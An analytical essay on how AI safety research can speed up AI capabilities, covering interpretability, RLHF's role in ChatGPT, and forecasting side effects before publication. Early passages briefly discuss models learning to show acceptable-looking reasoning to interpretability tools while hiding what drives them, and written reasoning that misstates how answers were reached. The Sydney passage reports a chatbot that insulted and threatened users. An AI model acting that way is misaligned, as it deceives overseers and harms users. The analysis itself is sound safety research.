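H3 shows how partial the understanding can be. Fu and colleagues knew why they had included each part of an H3 layer, which developers can't say of a design found by automated search. But knowing what a layer is meant to do doesn't reveal what billions of trained parameters have learned to do with it. Later designers were also free to change the architecture in any way that improved its performance, even if the changes made it harder to interpret.

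Training can also defeat transparency. If developers reward a model when an interpretability tool shows acceptable reasoning, the model may learn to produce reasoning that looks acceptable through the tool while something else drives its behaviour. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* acknowledges this danger and reports Olah's guess that models would become easier to interpret as they approached human-level ability, then harder again as they moved on to concepts that people don't share. If that is right, the benefit could fade just as systems became most dangerous.

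Christiano made a different version of the argument, about agents. An agent that breaks a task into steps written in ordinary language gives people many places to check what it is doing. It can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to be deceptive. He therefore preferred getting the same capability from agents rather than from bigger models.

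A critic replied that this described only one way of building agents, and that developers would probably get better results by training a model on whole tasks and rewarding success, which would encourage it to do more of its planning internally. Christiano expected such training to make only a marginal difference. He thought models would keep using steps that at least looked comprehensible.

Each was partly right. Written reasoning became much more important, as Christiano predicted. But developers also trained models to reason using reinforcement learning on the final result, as DeepSeek did with R1, and the gains were more than marginal. People can still read what these models write, but the text may not accurately describe how a model reached its answer. The argument is therefore stronger for methods whose intermediate steps people can inspect than for capable agents in general.

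Olah's team used an exercise that could help test this argument, in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools. Assessors could run it on two equally capable models, one designed through understanding and one through trial and error. The argument would have good support if they found the alterations more often in the first model, and still did so after developers had optimised it for commercial use. A better benchmark score for the first model would show only that understanding had increased capability.

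### Capabilities that favour defence or safety research

An ability can be dangerous when some people have it and still do more good than harm. Software that finds security flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders fix the flaws first. Which effect is larger depends on who gets the software first and how quickly they can act on what it finds.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as a combination of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to its effects. Better flaw-finding can reduce vulnerability by leaving fewer weaknesses to exploit, but it can also increase the hazard by creating more capable attackers. A safety team that counts only the first effect overlooks the harm its work may do, as does a team that looks only at its safety score.

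In 2025 and 2026, several organisations put forward versions of this argument. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to technical safety, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, is to have future AI systems improve human oversight or even make it unnecessary. Anthropic's work on automated alignment research has a similar aim. AISI views the open-model lag as time for defenders to prepare.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2025 model of AI safety, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use in their criticism of racing, gives a way to compare the two effects. The capability frontier is the level an actor has reached, and the safety range is the highest level it could develop or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range is above the frontier. Suppose the frontier is at level 10 and the safety range is at 12. A new research assistant that raises the frontier to 11 and the safety range to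 14 widens the margin from two levels to three. If the assistant is better at capability research and raises the frontier to 13 instead, the margin shrinks to one, even though safety research has made the same progress.

The outcome depends partly on how people use the assistant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that fierce competition gives developers a reason to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities. An assistant that could help safety researchers most may still be used mainly by capability researchers.

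Abilities that look defensive can also upset a balance that keeps people safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of AI that helps a state locate nuclear warheads and submarines. The state may want this for its own protection, but if it could destroy an enemy's weapons before the enemy responded, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it. The enemy might then put its forces on higher alert and treat ambiguous signs as the start of an attack.

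Some defences also depend on things that AI can't speed up much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that language models can improve political deliberation, but they argue that legislation, international agreements and institutional changes still take time. Similarly, if AI lets engineers fix a software flaw in a day, a hospital that takes months to install the fix remains vulnerable until it does.

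Research that measures dangerous abilities raises a similar problem. To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to build a good agent around it, and other people may copy the agent. Christiano defended sharing such work in 2023, including small improvements to agents that were hard to separate from the results. He thought sharing would mainly benefit people outside the field, who knew less than developers about what the models could do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times the harms of acceleration.

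The benefits depend on people acting on what they learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers can't stop or slow down, there is little to gain from discovering that their next system is unsafe. This applies to much safety research, including tests for dangerous abilities and hidden objectives. An evaluator who publishes a better agent therefore needs some reason to expect that a worrying result would change what developers or governments do.

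Evidence for this fourth argument would have to come from what defenders and attackers achieve. In cybersecurity, researchers could count the serious weaknesses defenders repair with a new model before attackers get similar abilities, and compare this with the attacks the model makes possible. For an AI research assistant, a company could compare how much the assistant speeds up its safety teams and its capability teams, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

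The lag between closed and open models gives defenders the time to prepare that this argument depends on, but AISI's estimates don't show how much of that time defenders used. A safety team that expects its capability gain to favour defence therefore has to explain which defenders will use it and why they will be ready before attackers are.

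## Attention, investment and talent: the dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

A safety method can speed up AI development without making any model more capable if it helps turn a model into a popular product that attracts money, competitors and staff to the field. RLHF is the usual example. Safety researchers developed it, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT set off a rush of investment. In early 2023, Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF from the start, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about how much of that rush the research had caused.

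### Why safety researchers developed RLHF

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgments in 2015. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing the idea with preferences generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues then trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

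The safety problem was that people often can't write down what they want as a formula. A robot that cleans tables needs a reward calculated from its sensors, and a simple formula may reward behaviour that nobody intended. Christiano and colleagues linked this to the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values. They also wrote in their opening paragraph that solving the problem would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning, so they expected a capability benefit from the beginning.

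In their experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to give each clip a total reward R that predicted these choices:

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the rewards are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. The agent then learned to maximize the predicted reward. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach an agent to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula.

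Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He expected it to run into problems when people could no longer judge an AI system's work, but many proposed solutions also rely on expensive human judgments. In one, AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, who favoured this approach, started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to apply human feedback to language models. The team finished its first project in 2019, and a follow-up made the method look ready for use in products.

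### What the InstructGPT paper measured

The product work led to InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict internet text and often failed to do what users asked. They first used supervised training, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate examples of good answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors also ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train the model further with RLHF.

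| Alternative, also with 175 billion parameters | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to help it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised training only | 73.4% |

Contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when someone asked it to be. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, so the model usually followed harmful instructions too.

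General ability changed much less. RLHF at first lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some training of the kind originally used for GPT-3. InstructGPT then scored higher than GPT-3 on one test but still lower on others. OpenAI later reported a similar result for GPT-4, whose average score on a set of exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Hendrycks and Mazeika's two-step procedure would probably have shown little or no capability externality in either case.

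InstructGPT's RLHF stage used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models. This was good news for people who wanted companies to invest in alignment, but companies could also use RLHF to make a much more useful commercial product with little extra computing power.

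### The $10 billion estimate

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

Habryka thought people should treat ChatGPT as equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and increased OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he described as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

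ChatGPT also used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which was more capable than GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it for conversation. ChatGPT seemed to remember more of a conversation, too. Christiano thought the most important changes were that ordinary people could easily use ChatGPT and that it talked to them directly, whereas OpenAI had designed its earlier service for software developers. He thought that the public had underestimated language models and that ChatGPT showed people what these models could already do.

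He also thought $10 billion was far too much to attribute to one product. If people gave full credit in the same way to GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else that mattered, the effects would add up to much more than the actual variation in investment.

In reply, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google. He thought it might vary by 50% from year to year, and that about half of that variation might depend on which products succeeded. On those figures, product success would account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that.

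Christiano accepted this more readily, because he had not realised how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. He also noticed a mistake in his objection. When many independent factors affect investment, the squares of their effects add up to the total variance. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent factors could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

Another participant thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in total. The same $10 billion would then be a 20% increase in their spending, rather than the 2% to 5% that Christiano calculated from Habryka's total. People therefore can't infer much about acceleration from a dollar figure unless they also agree on what counts as AI investment.

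When Christiano and Habryka converted the extra investment into time, their views were closer than their first comments suggested. Christiano estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

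Habryka attributed at least 50% of this to RLHF. Christiano didn't give a figure, so the 10% in this table is only an illustration of his view that RLHF mattered much less.

| Estimate of ChatGPT's effect | If RLHF caused 10% of it | If RLHF caused 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 1 to 4 weeks | 0.7 to 3 days | 3.5 to 14 days |
| Habryka: 8 to 16 weeks | 6 to 11 days | 4 to 8 weeks |

Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2023, which fits Habryka's fear of an arms race. But GPT-4, coding tools and agents also attracted investment, so the growth alone doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed. The coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth depend heavily on models' general ability, so RLHF probably explains less of the recent growth in investment than of the initial surge.

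### Whether supervised training would have been enough

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Habryka disagreed and called this the likely crux. He thought good examples would have been much harder to produce, and that companies needed RLHF to stop chatbots from saying controversial things.

The InstructGPT results give some support to Habryka. Under the formula from the 2017 paper, an 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.73, and a 73.4% preference for InstructGPT over the supervised model corresponds to a gap of 1.02. By this measure, RLHF would account for almost 60% of the total improvement and supervised training for the rest.

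This split is very rough. The same calculation implies that a good prompt alone closes nearly half of the gap, which would make prompting slightly better than supervised training, but Ouyang and colleagues ranked supervised training higher. The RLHF model had also learned from tens of thousands of extra prompts. Contractors who compare two answers side by side may notice differences that wouldn't affect someone trying a chatbot for the first time. The supervised model won about a quarter of its comparisons with InstructGPT, so it might have impressed people too.

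Another participant suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely by its bad answers. The toxicity tests don't support this. The supervised model was the least toxic of those tested, though contractors liked its outputs least, perhaps because they were very short or broken.

Habryka found what he thought was better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. He relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not. Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of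 conversations. Sydney shows that a powerful model's bad behaviour can embarrass its owner, but not that RLHF was the only way to fix it.

### How much sooner RLHF arrived

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, safety researchers didn't accelerate AI unless the method would have come later without them. Christiano expected that John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success.

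Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety. He wanted to see an RLHF team at a company with no connection to Christiano's circle, and didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but one of Sparrow's authors, Irving, had come from OpenAI, so Habryka had a point about the period before ChatGPT. Meta then used RLHF for its Llama 2 chat models, released in July 2023, within eight months of ChatGPT. But Meta had published research to follow and a strong commercial reason to adopt the method, so we can't tell from this how long it would have needed to invent RLHF itself.

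One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. He was right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they could study it a year earlier, but companies could also start selling products made with it that much sooner.

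Christiano admitted that the head start had been less useful for safety than he had hoped. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF, including debate, didn't work well with GPT-3, and the models it needed were about 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on something better suited to small models, an objection he found fairly compelling. But he also expected that avoiding RLHF would mostly have delayed progress and made it more abrupt later.

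He thought people would have realised what language models could do by the time of GPT-4, if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the same rush had begun then, ChatGPT would have brought forward an extra $10 billion a year by three and a half months, or about $3 billion in total. But OpenAI offered GPT-4 through ChatGPT, to an already attentive audience, so nobody can tell how the public would have reacted to GPT-4 alone.

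In a note he added later, Christiano made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He guessed that this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top 10.

A few days is a large acceleration for one person to cause, since under the critic's assumption in the 2023 forum exchange, all safety researchers together might bring dangerous systems 36 days closer over ten years. Christiano agreed that the acceleration was large in some sense, but didn't think it was a major harm, because people in 2018 were doing little each week to reduce the risks from AI. His estimate covers his own work, not everything that other people later did with RLHF.

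### Safety reputations and interpretability companies

A company's reputation for safety can help it raise money, even if its safety research has no effect on its models. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of about $32 billion in April 2025 without releasing a product. Its name and stated purpose are about safety, but Sutskever was also one of the most successful capability researchers. Investors may have paid mainly for that record, and the valuation doesn't measure how much they valued the promise of safety.

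A reputation for safety can also affect recruitment and regulation. Some engineers who worry about AI will join a company they consider responsible but refuse to join its rivals, and legislators may regulate that company less strictly. If the company then trains frontier models, its safety research has helped capability research, though the effect would not appear in any paper. But the money and engineers might otherwise have gone to a less careful rival, in which case only part of their contribution to capabilities is extra acceleration.

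Goodfire sells tools based on mechanistic interpretability. It raised $50 million in April 2025, from investors that included Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. This money funds research into how models work, some of which safety researchers can use. But customers pay for models that work better, so the company has a reason to favour the findings that most help improve them. The sums raised are tiny compared with what the largest AI companies spend, and the valuation reflects what investors hope to earn, not the company's effect on AI progress.

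### People who move between safety and capabilities

Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who wrote the 2017 paper with four others, went on to help create GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano thought such involvement was a better argument against the safety community than RLHF was. Training GPT-3 was deliberate capability work, but concern about safety may have brought some of the people who did it into the field.

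Training programmes raise the same worry, because a graduate who has learned to run experiments on language models can take a job improving them. Suppose 20 of a programme's 200 graduates join the 20,000 people already working in capability research, increasing their number by 0.1%. The critic in the forum exchange guessed that 10% more people would speed up progress by about 3%. At that rate, these 20 would speed it up by about 0.03%, or one day over ten years. If 15 of them would have gone into capability research anyway, the programme is responsible for only about a quarter of a day.

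The other 180 graduates may easily make up for this if they do useful safety work. But the average could be misleading, because one exceptional graduate might have as much effect as Christiano thinks he had. To estimate its side effect, a programme would need to know where its graduates work several years later and where similar applicants it rejected ended up. Counting graduates at AI companies isn't enough, because many of them do safety research there.

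### Safer products that companies release sooner

Companies are reluctant to sell a system that fails in obvious and embarrassing ways. If safety research fixes those failures, a company may release the system sooner. This is good if the remaining risks are small, but bad if the fix makes a dangerous system look acceptable.

For example, suppose a company will release a system if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%, while everyone else would want the chance to be far lower. A new safety method cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. The company would have held back the original system but releases the improved one, so the method raises the risk to the public from zero to 4%. If the company had been willing to release the system at 10%, the same method would have cut the risk by more than half, so its value depends on what the company would have done without it.

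RLHF made models less likely to invent facts, but it could also hide problems by training models only to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano doubted that companies would have looked for deeper solutions without RLHF. He expected them to use other quick fixes, such as supervised training, and pointed out that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF.

Automated safety research like that of Chen and colleagues could make these fixes much cheaper. If it becomes reliable, companies will have less reason to delay a release while people work on a model's behaviour, but the fixes may cover only the failures that someone thought to test for.

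### Whether anyone can charge these effects to a paper

ChatGPT depended on the 2017 paper, the later experiments with language models, InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and the decision to offer a free chat website. Suppose it would have arrived four weeks later without any one of these five. Adding up their separate effects would give 20 weeks, although ChatGPT arrived only four weeks sooner. A researcher deciding whether to do one of the projects should count the full four weeks, because the decision changes the arrival date by that much. A funder adding up the harm from several projects has to divide the four weeks among them, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

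Hendrycks avoids the problem by counting only gains in general ability. He objects that counting every source of attention would condemn even public discussion of AI risk. Similarly, people could use the fear of a false sense of security to cut funding for almost any safety research.

This is a good argument against forbidding every indirect effect, but not a reason to ignore large ones. Even Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release is of the same order as the critic's 36 days for all safety researchers over ten years. The defender of Hendrycks's position had also cited InstructGPT as an example of harm, because it helped ChatGPT arrive much earlier, made Google more competitive and brought billions of dollars into AGI projects. Most of that harm came through attention and money, which a narrow measure of general ability leaves out.

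The critic blamed OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot well before ChatGPT and used it for research without publicity, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. The effect of the same safety method on public attention therefore depended heavily on what a company did with it. The critic wanted people to object when a company deliberately generates hype, and thought that opposing safety research because it makes products more viable would do little to slow progress and have large downsides.

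Anthropic's restraint is good evidence that RLHF didn't make a public launch inevitable. But that restraint delayed the rush only until another company released a similar product, and Anthropic launched its own chatbot, Claude, in March 2023. Researchers who publish a method can't rely on every company that uses it to hold back. They have much more control over the attention they create themselves, for example by releasing a public demonstration with a paper or advertising the method as a way to build better products.

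## Predicting capability side effects before publication

Researchers who want to avoid a capability side effect have to estimate it before they publish, when nobody outside the team has tried to use the result. A published finding speeds up capability research only if capability researchers notice it, find a use for it, get it to work on large models, and wouldn't soon have found it themselves. A team can estimate the expected number of days lost by multiplying the probabilities of these four conditions together, then multiplying by the number of days lost if all four hold.

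### An estimate with invented probabilities

Suppose an interpretability team is about to publish a finding about how transformers store facts. The team guesses that if all four steps happen, dangerous systems will arrive 10 days sooner. With the best guesses in this table, the chance of all four happening is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6%, so the expected loss is 0.6% of 10 days, or 86 minutes. The last column shows how the expected loss changes when the team varies one probability and keeps the others at their best guesses.

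| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability researchers notice the finding | 50% | 40% to 60% | 69 to 104 minutes |
| They find a use for it | 10% | 1% to 50% | 9 minutes to 7.2 hours |
| It works on large models | 30% | 20% to 40% | 58 to 115 minutes |
| Nobody else would have found it soon | 40% | 30% to 50% | 65 to 108 minutes |

Uncertainty about whether anyone can use the finding changes the answer by a factor of 50. Uncertainty about the other three probabilities changes it by a factor of 5, even when all three vary together. The team would therefore learn more by looking for possible uses for a day than by refining the other guesses for a week.

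Capability researchers are more likely to notice a finding if it is usable, so the two probabilities aren't independent. Suppose 10% of findings are usable, and capability researchers notice 95% of the usable ones and 45% of the rest. They notice 50% overall, so multiplying 50% by 10% gives a 5% chance that a finding is both noticed and usable. The true figure is 9.5%. The team can avoid this mistake by estimating the share of noticed findings that are usable, which here is 19%, and multiplying that by the 50%. A finding with an obvious use may also be one that somebody else was about to make, which would reduce the expected loss from publishing it.

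Possible uses are also the hardest part to foresee. To predict H3 from the induction-heads study, a forecaster in March 2022 would have had to guess that someone would use an explanation of transformers to fix weaknesses in a competing architecture.

### Whether obscurity makes a result safe

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, has argued that the first step usually fails. Most papers get almost no citations, and many of the people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. Theoretical ideas usually take months or more to put into practice, and most don't work, so practitioners sensibly ignore them until someone shows that they work. Wentworth thought that an impressive demonstration or a famous author could change this, but that most theoretical alignment work had neither.

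Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the people to worry about are those trying to build a new kind of AI, not average practitioners. He argued that they know which pieces are missing and will search obscure literature for them, much as the designer of the first rocket would have read about heat-resistant tiles rather than faster trains. Wentworth largely accepted this. Very few people had published technical work on abstraction, his own subject, so anyone looking for it might well find his work.

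Byrnes's reply improves the estimate by considering which researchers read a paper. If 1% of machine learning researchers read it, the chance that it reaches someone who can use it could be far above 1%, because the people who can use it are the most likely to look. Automated research probably raises this chance further. Chen and colleagues' agents begin by surveying the literature, and an agent can read thousands of papers that no person would have time for, though it still has to recognise which ones matter.

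Another participant worried that a researcher could publish many harmless-looking pieces and recognise the danger only when a single piece was missing, by which time anyone could supply it. Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% of the insights needed to build something would reduce the time until an outsider built it by about 10%, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration would reduce it by perhaps 20%. He presented these as small effects, but if the outsider would otherwise have needed five years, 10% is six months, which could be a serious loss if the result were an important step towards dangerous systems.

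### Rules of thumb for different kinds of work

Alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggested judging interpretability work partly by its type. They thought foundational insights carried the most risk because they could lead to major changes in architecture or training. They saw less risk in methods for detecting something inside a model, such as a probe, which is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to identify whether a particular concept is present. They considered work that adds evidence for an earlier finding, such as another example of a known kind of circuit, to be very low risk.

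The rule for foundational insights fits the induction-heads study, which was about how transformers learn from context. The rule for detection methods is less reliable. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves say that developers could improve models much faster if they could reliably detect whether a network had learned a concept. A probe that detects only one unwanted behaviour is probably low risk, but a general tool for finding out what a model has learned might not be.

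Extra evidence can also matter more than their rule suggests. An alignment researcher argued elsewhere that high-level ideas are worth little because there are so many of them, and that it is more valuable to know which ones are correct. If so, a paper that confirms a known mechanism in a very large model could help capability research more than the speculative paper that proposed it. "Very low risk" seems right for a paper that describes one more circuit in a small model, but not for one that gives the first convincing evidence that a finding holds at scale.

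Another participant in that discussion named some results that researchers should think twice about publishing: a better way to set a network's starting parameters, a more efficient way to use processors, or any other inexpensive improvement to training that the team has confirmed in experiments. The participant thought researchers would rarely produce these by accident, because testing them takes deliberate effort. Such a test is a good warning sign of direct gains, but this criterion would have missed the induction-heads study, which didn't test a new training method.

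Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, recommends asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher in a way that doesn't depend on better understanding of models. He thinks indirect effects, such as someone later building on a fundamental insight, are too hard to track and that worrying about them would paralyse the field. His test may be a reasonable use of limited attention, but it leaves out some of the effects people fear most, so a paper that passes it may still have a large side effect.

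### Why a harmless record is weak evidence

Hobbhahn and Chan warn that someone who has published five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one will also be harmless, because the effects of research are probably very uneven, or heavy-tailed.

Even a much longer record leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose a team has published 30 papers and none has had a serious side effect. If each paper had the same independent chance of causing one, the record would rule out only chances above about 10%, with 95% confidence. The record is also not much help if the next paper is of a different kind. And a company may have used one of the 30 papers without telling anyone.

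Heavy tails affect the size of the loss as well as its probability. The interpretability team in the example assumed a loss of 10 days if all four steps happened. That figure could be the average of two very different outcomes, such as a 90% chance of losing one day and a 10% chance of losing 91. A forecaster who used only the most likely outcome would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of 10.

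Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that a breakthrough in understanding superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, could greatly help both safety and capability. It could make language models much easier to interpret and much cheaper to run. For a paper like this, a forecaster would have to predict two rare outcomes and judge which would be larger.

### Tests of research forecasting

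Some recent studies test a simpler skill, predicting which of two machine-learning ideas will score higher. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had scored higher on more benchmarks. They recruited 25 experts in language research, five for each of five topics. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a similar test from public leaderboards and trained a model with only 8 billion parameters.

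| Study | Forecaster | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Majority vote of five experts | 45 language pairs | 48.9% |
| | Best expert on each topic | Same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | Same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | All 1,585 pairs | 77.0% |
| | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6% |
| Mule and colleagues | Fine-tuned small model | 869 language pairs | 77.1% |
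| | GPT-5 | Same 869 pairs | 61.1% |
| | Fine-tuned small model | 705 pairs from other fields | 45.7% |
| | GPT-5 | Same 705 pairs | 46.0% |

The experts answered once per pair, so guessing would have given them 50%. The models were given each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct winner both times. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%, while one that chose arbitrarily but consistently would score 50%. The models' scores of about 46% outside language research are therefore little evidence that they can predict the winner.

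The experts did no better than chance, though they spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The comparison between the experts and the fine-tuned system is also quite uncertain, because the system got just seven more of the 45 pairs right. The 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%, and the experts' runs from 35% to 63%. The result on all 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that a trained model can predict winners. The unpublished pairs are a better test of new ideas, but 21 correct answers out of 33 could still be luck.

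*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict how much a change to a program would alter its score, rather than just pick a winner. Three AI models proposed changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks, then carried them out. For half of the proposals, their instructions were to suggest a plausible change that would make the score worse. Five models then predicted the new scores from the existing program, the idea and the altered code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the 269 usable ideas, whereas always predicting a worse score would have been right at most about 57% of the time. Its forecasts accounted for 49% of the variation in outcomes.

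Bansal and colleagues say that all five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. However, a forecaster with imperfect information should make cautious predictions, and Opus 5.5's were slightly too extreme. Its results imply that when it predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the average gain was about 0.8. It couldn't pick out the biggest successes in advance, which is a serious limitation if a few large effects matter most, and telling it to predict bigger changes wouldn't fix that.

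Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 94% of the variation on one text task and 39% on a dog-breed identification task. For one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change meant to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, but the score rose by one standard deviation.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from longer research projects. The models could see each project's earlier experiments and results. Repeating the last score gave an average scaled error of 0.61, and random variation between runs made it impossible to get below about 0.21. The best models closed half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

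These experiments were mostly variations on known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model check 540 of the models' final submissions for novelty, and it found no components that were new to the literature. Their forecasting results therefore don't show how well anyone could predict the effects of a foundational insight.

Judging whether someone else would have found the result anyway requires a different kind of forecast. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a field's literature up to a certain date and asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue next. Another model then compared the ideas with later papers. Li and colleagues caution that a match doesn't necessarily mean a model predicted the work precisely, since some models make broader forecasts than others. A safety team would also need to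 know how soon someone else would have reached its particular result, which a list of likely topics doesn't show.

### What nobody has tested

In the tests of experimental outcomes, forecasters pick the better of two ideas, knowing the score the ideas are supposed to improve. Someone predicting a side effect also has to think of the application, which is much harder. A question like those in the tests would be whether H3's layers would beat existing state space models, but nobody could have asked that before someone thought of H3. Ren and colleagues thought it was hard even to guess which safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.

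No known study has scored forecasts of capability side effects against what later happened. The answers on published x-risk sheets are loosely forecasts, but they generally give no probabilities or dates, so nobody can score them properly. A better test would be to ask forecasters for the probability that a capability paper will build on a given safety result within three years, then check whether one did. Testing language models on old papers would be quicker, but a model trained on text about H3 may already have information about how the induction-heads study was used, so its answer wouldn't be a real forecast.

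The test would need many papers because serious side effects are probably rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 papers have one. A forecaster who always answers "no" will be right 99.5% of the time but miss all 5. A more useful forecaster might catch 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. That would leave about 104 papers to examine more closely, though only 4 of them would have a serious side effect.

Checking the outcomes would also be hard. H3's designers cited the study they drew on, but a company that keeps its methods secret may never reveal that it used a safety paper. The test would record that paper as harmless, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted the company's use of it would lose points.

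## Who can judge a paper's capability side effects

Nobody has scored forecasts of capability side effects, so a research team that wants a second opinion can't choose a judge by track record. It can only compare what possible judges know, what they stand to gain from a particular answer, and when they can still influence the project.

| Judge | What they know | What they stand to gain | When they can act |
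|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The result, including tests they left out of the paper | Publications, jobs and grants | From the choice of project onwards |
| Senior colleagues | Related work and how others used it | Success for their field, and sometimes a share of the credit | Whenever the authors ask |
| Peer reviewers | The finished paper and its literature | Usually little, though some are rivals or could use the method | After most of the work is over |
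| Funders | The plan and the competing proposals | A record of successful grants | Before the work starts |
| Staff of leading laboratories | Whether their own company already has the technique | Pay, shares and an advantage over rivals | Only if the authors consult them |
| Independent boards | What the authors and outside experts tell them | Ideally nothing | Whenever a funder or employer requires their approval |
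| AI models used as raters | The published literature | Nothing themselves, but their developers have commercial interests | At any stage |

### Authors and their senior colleagues

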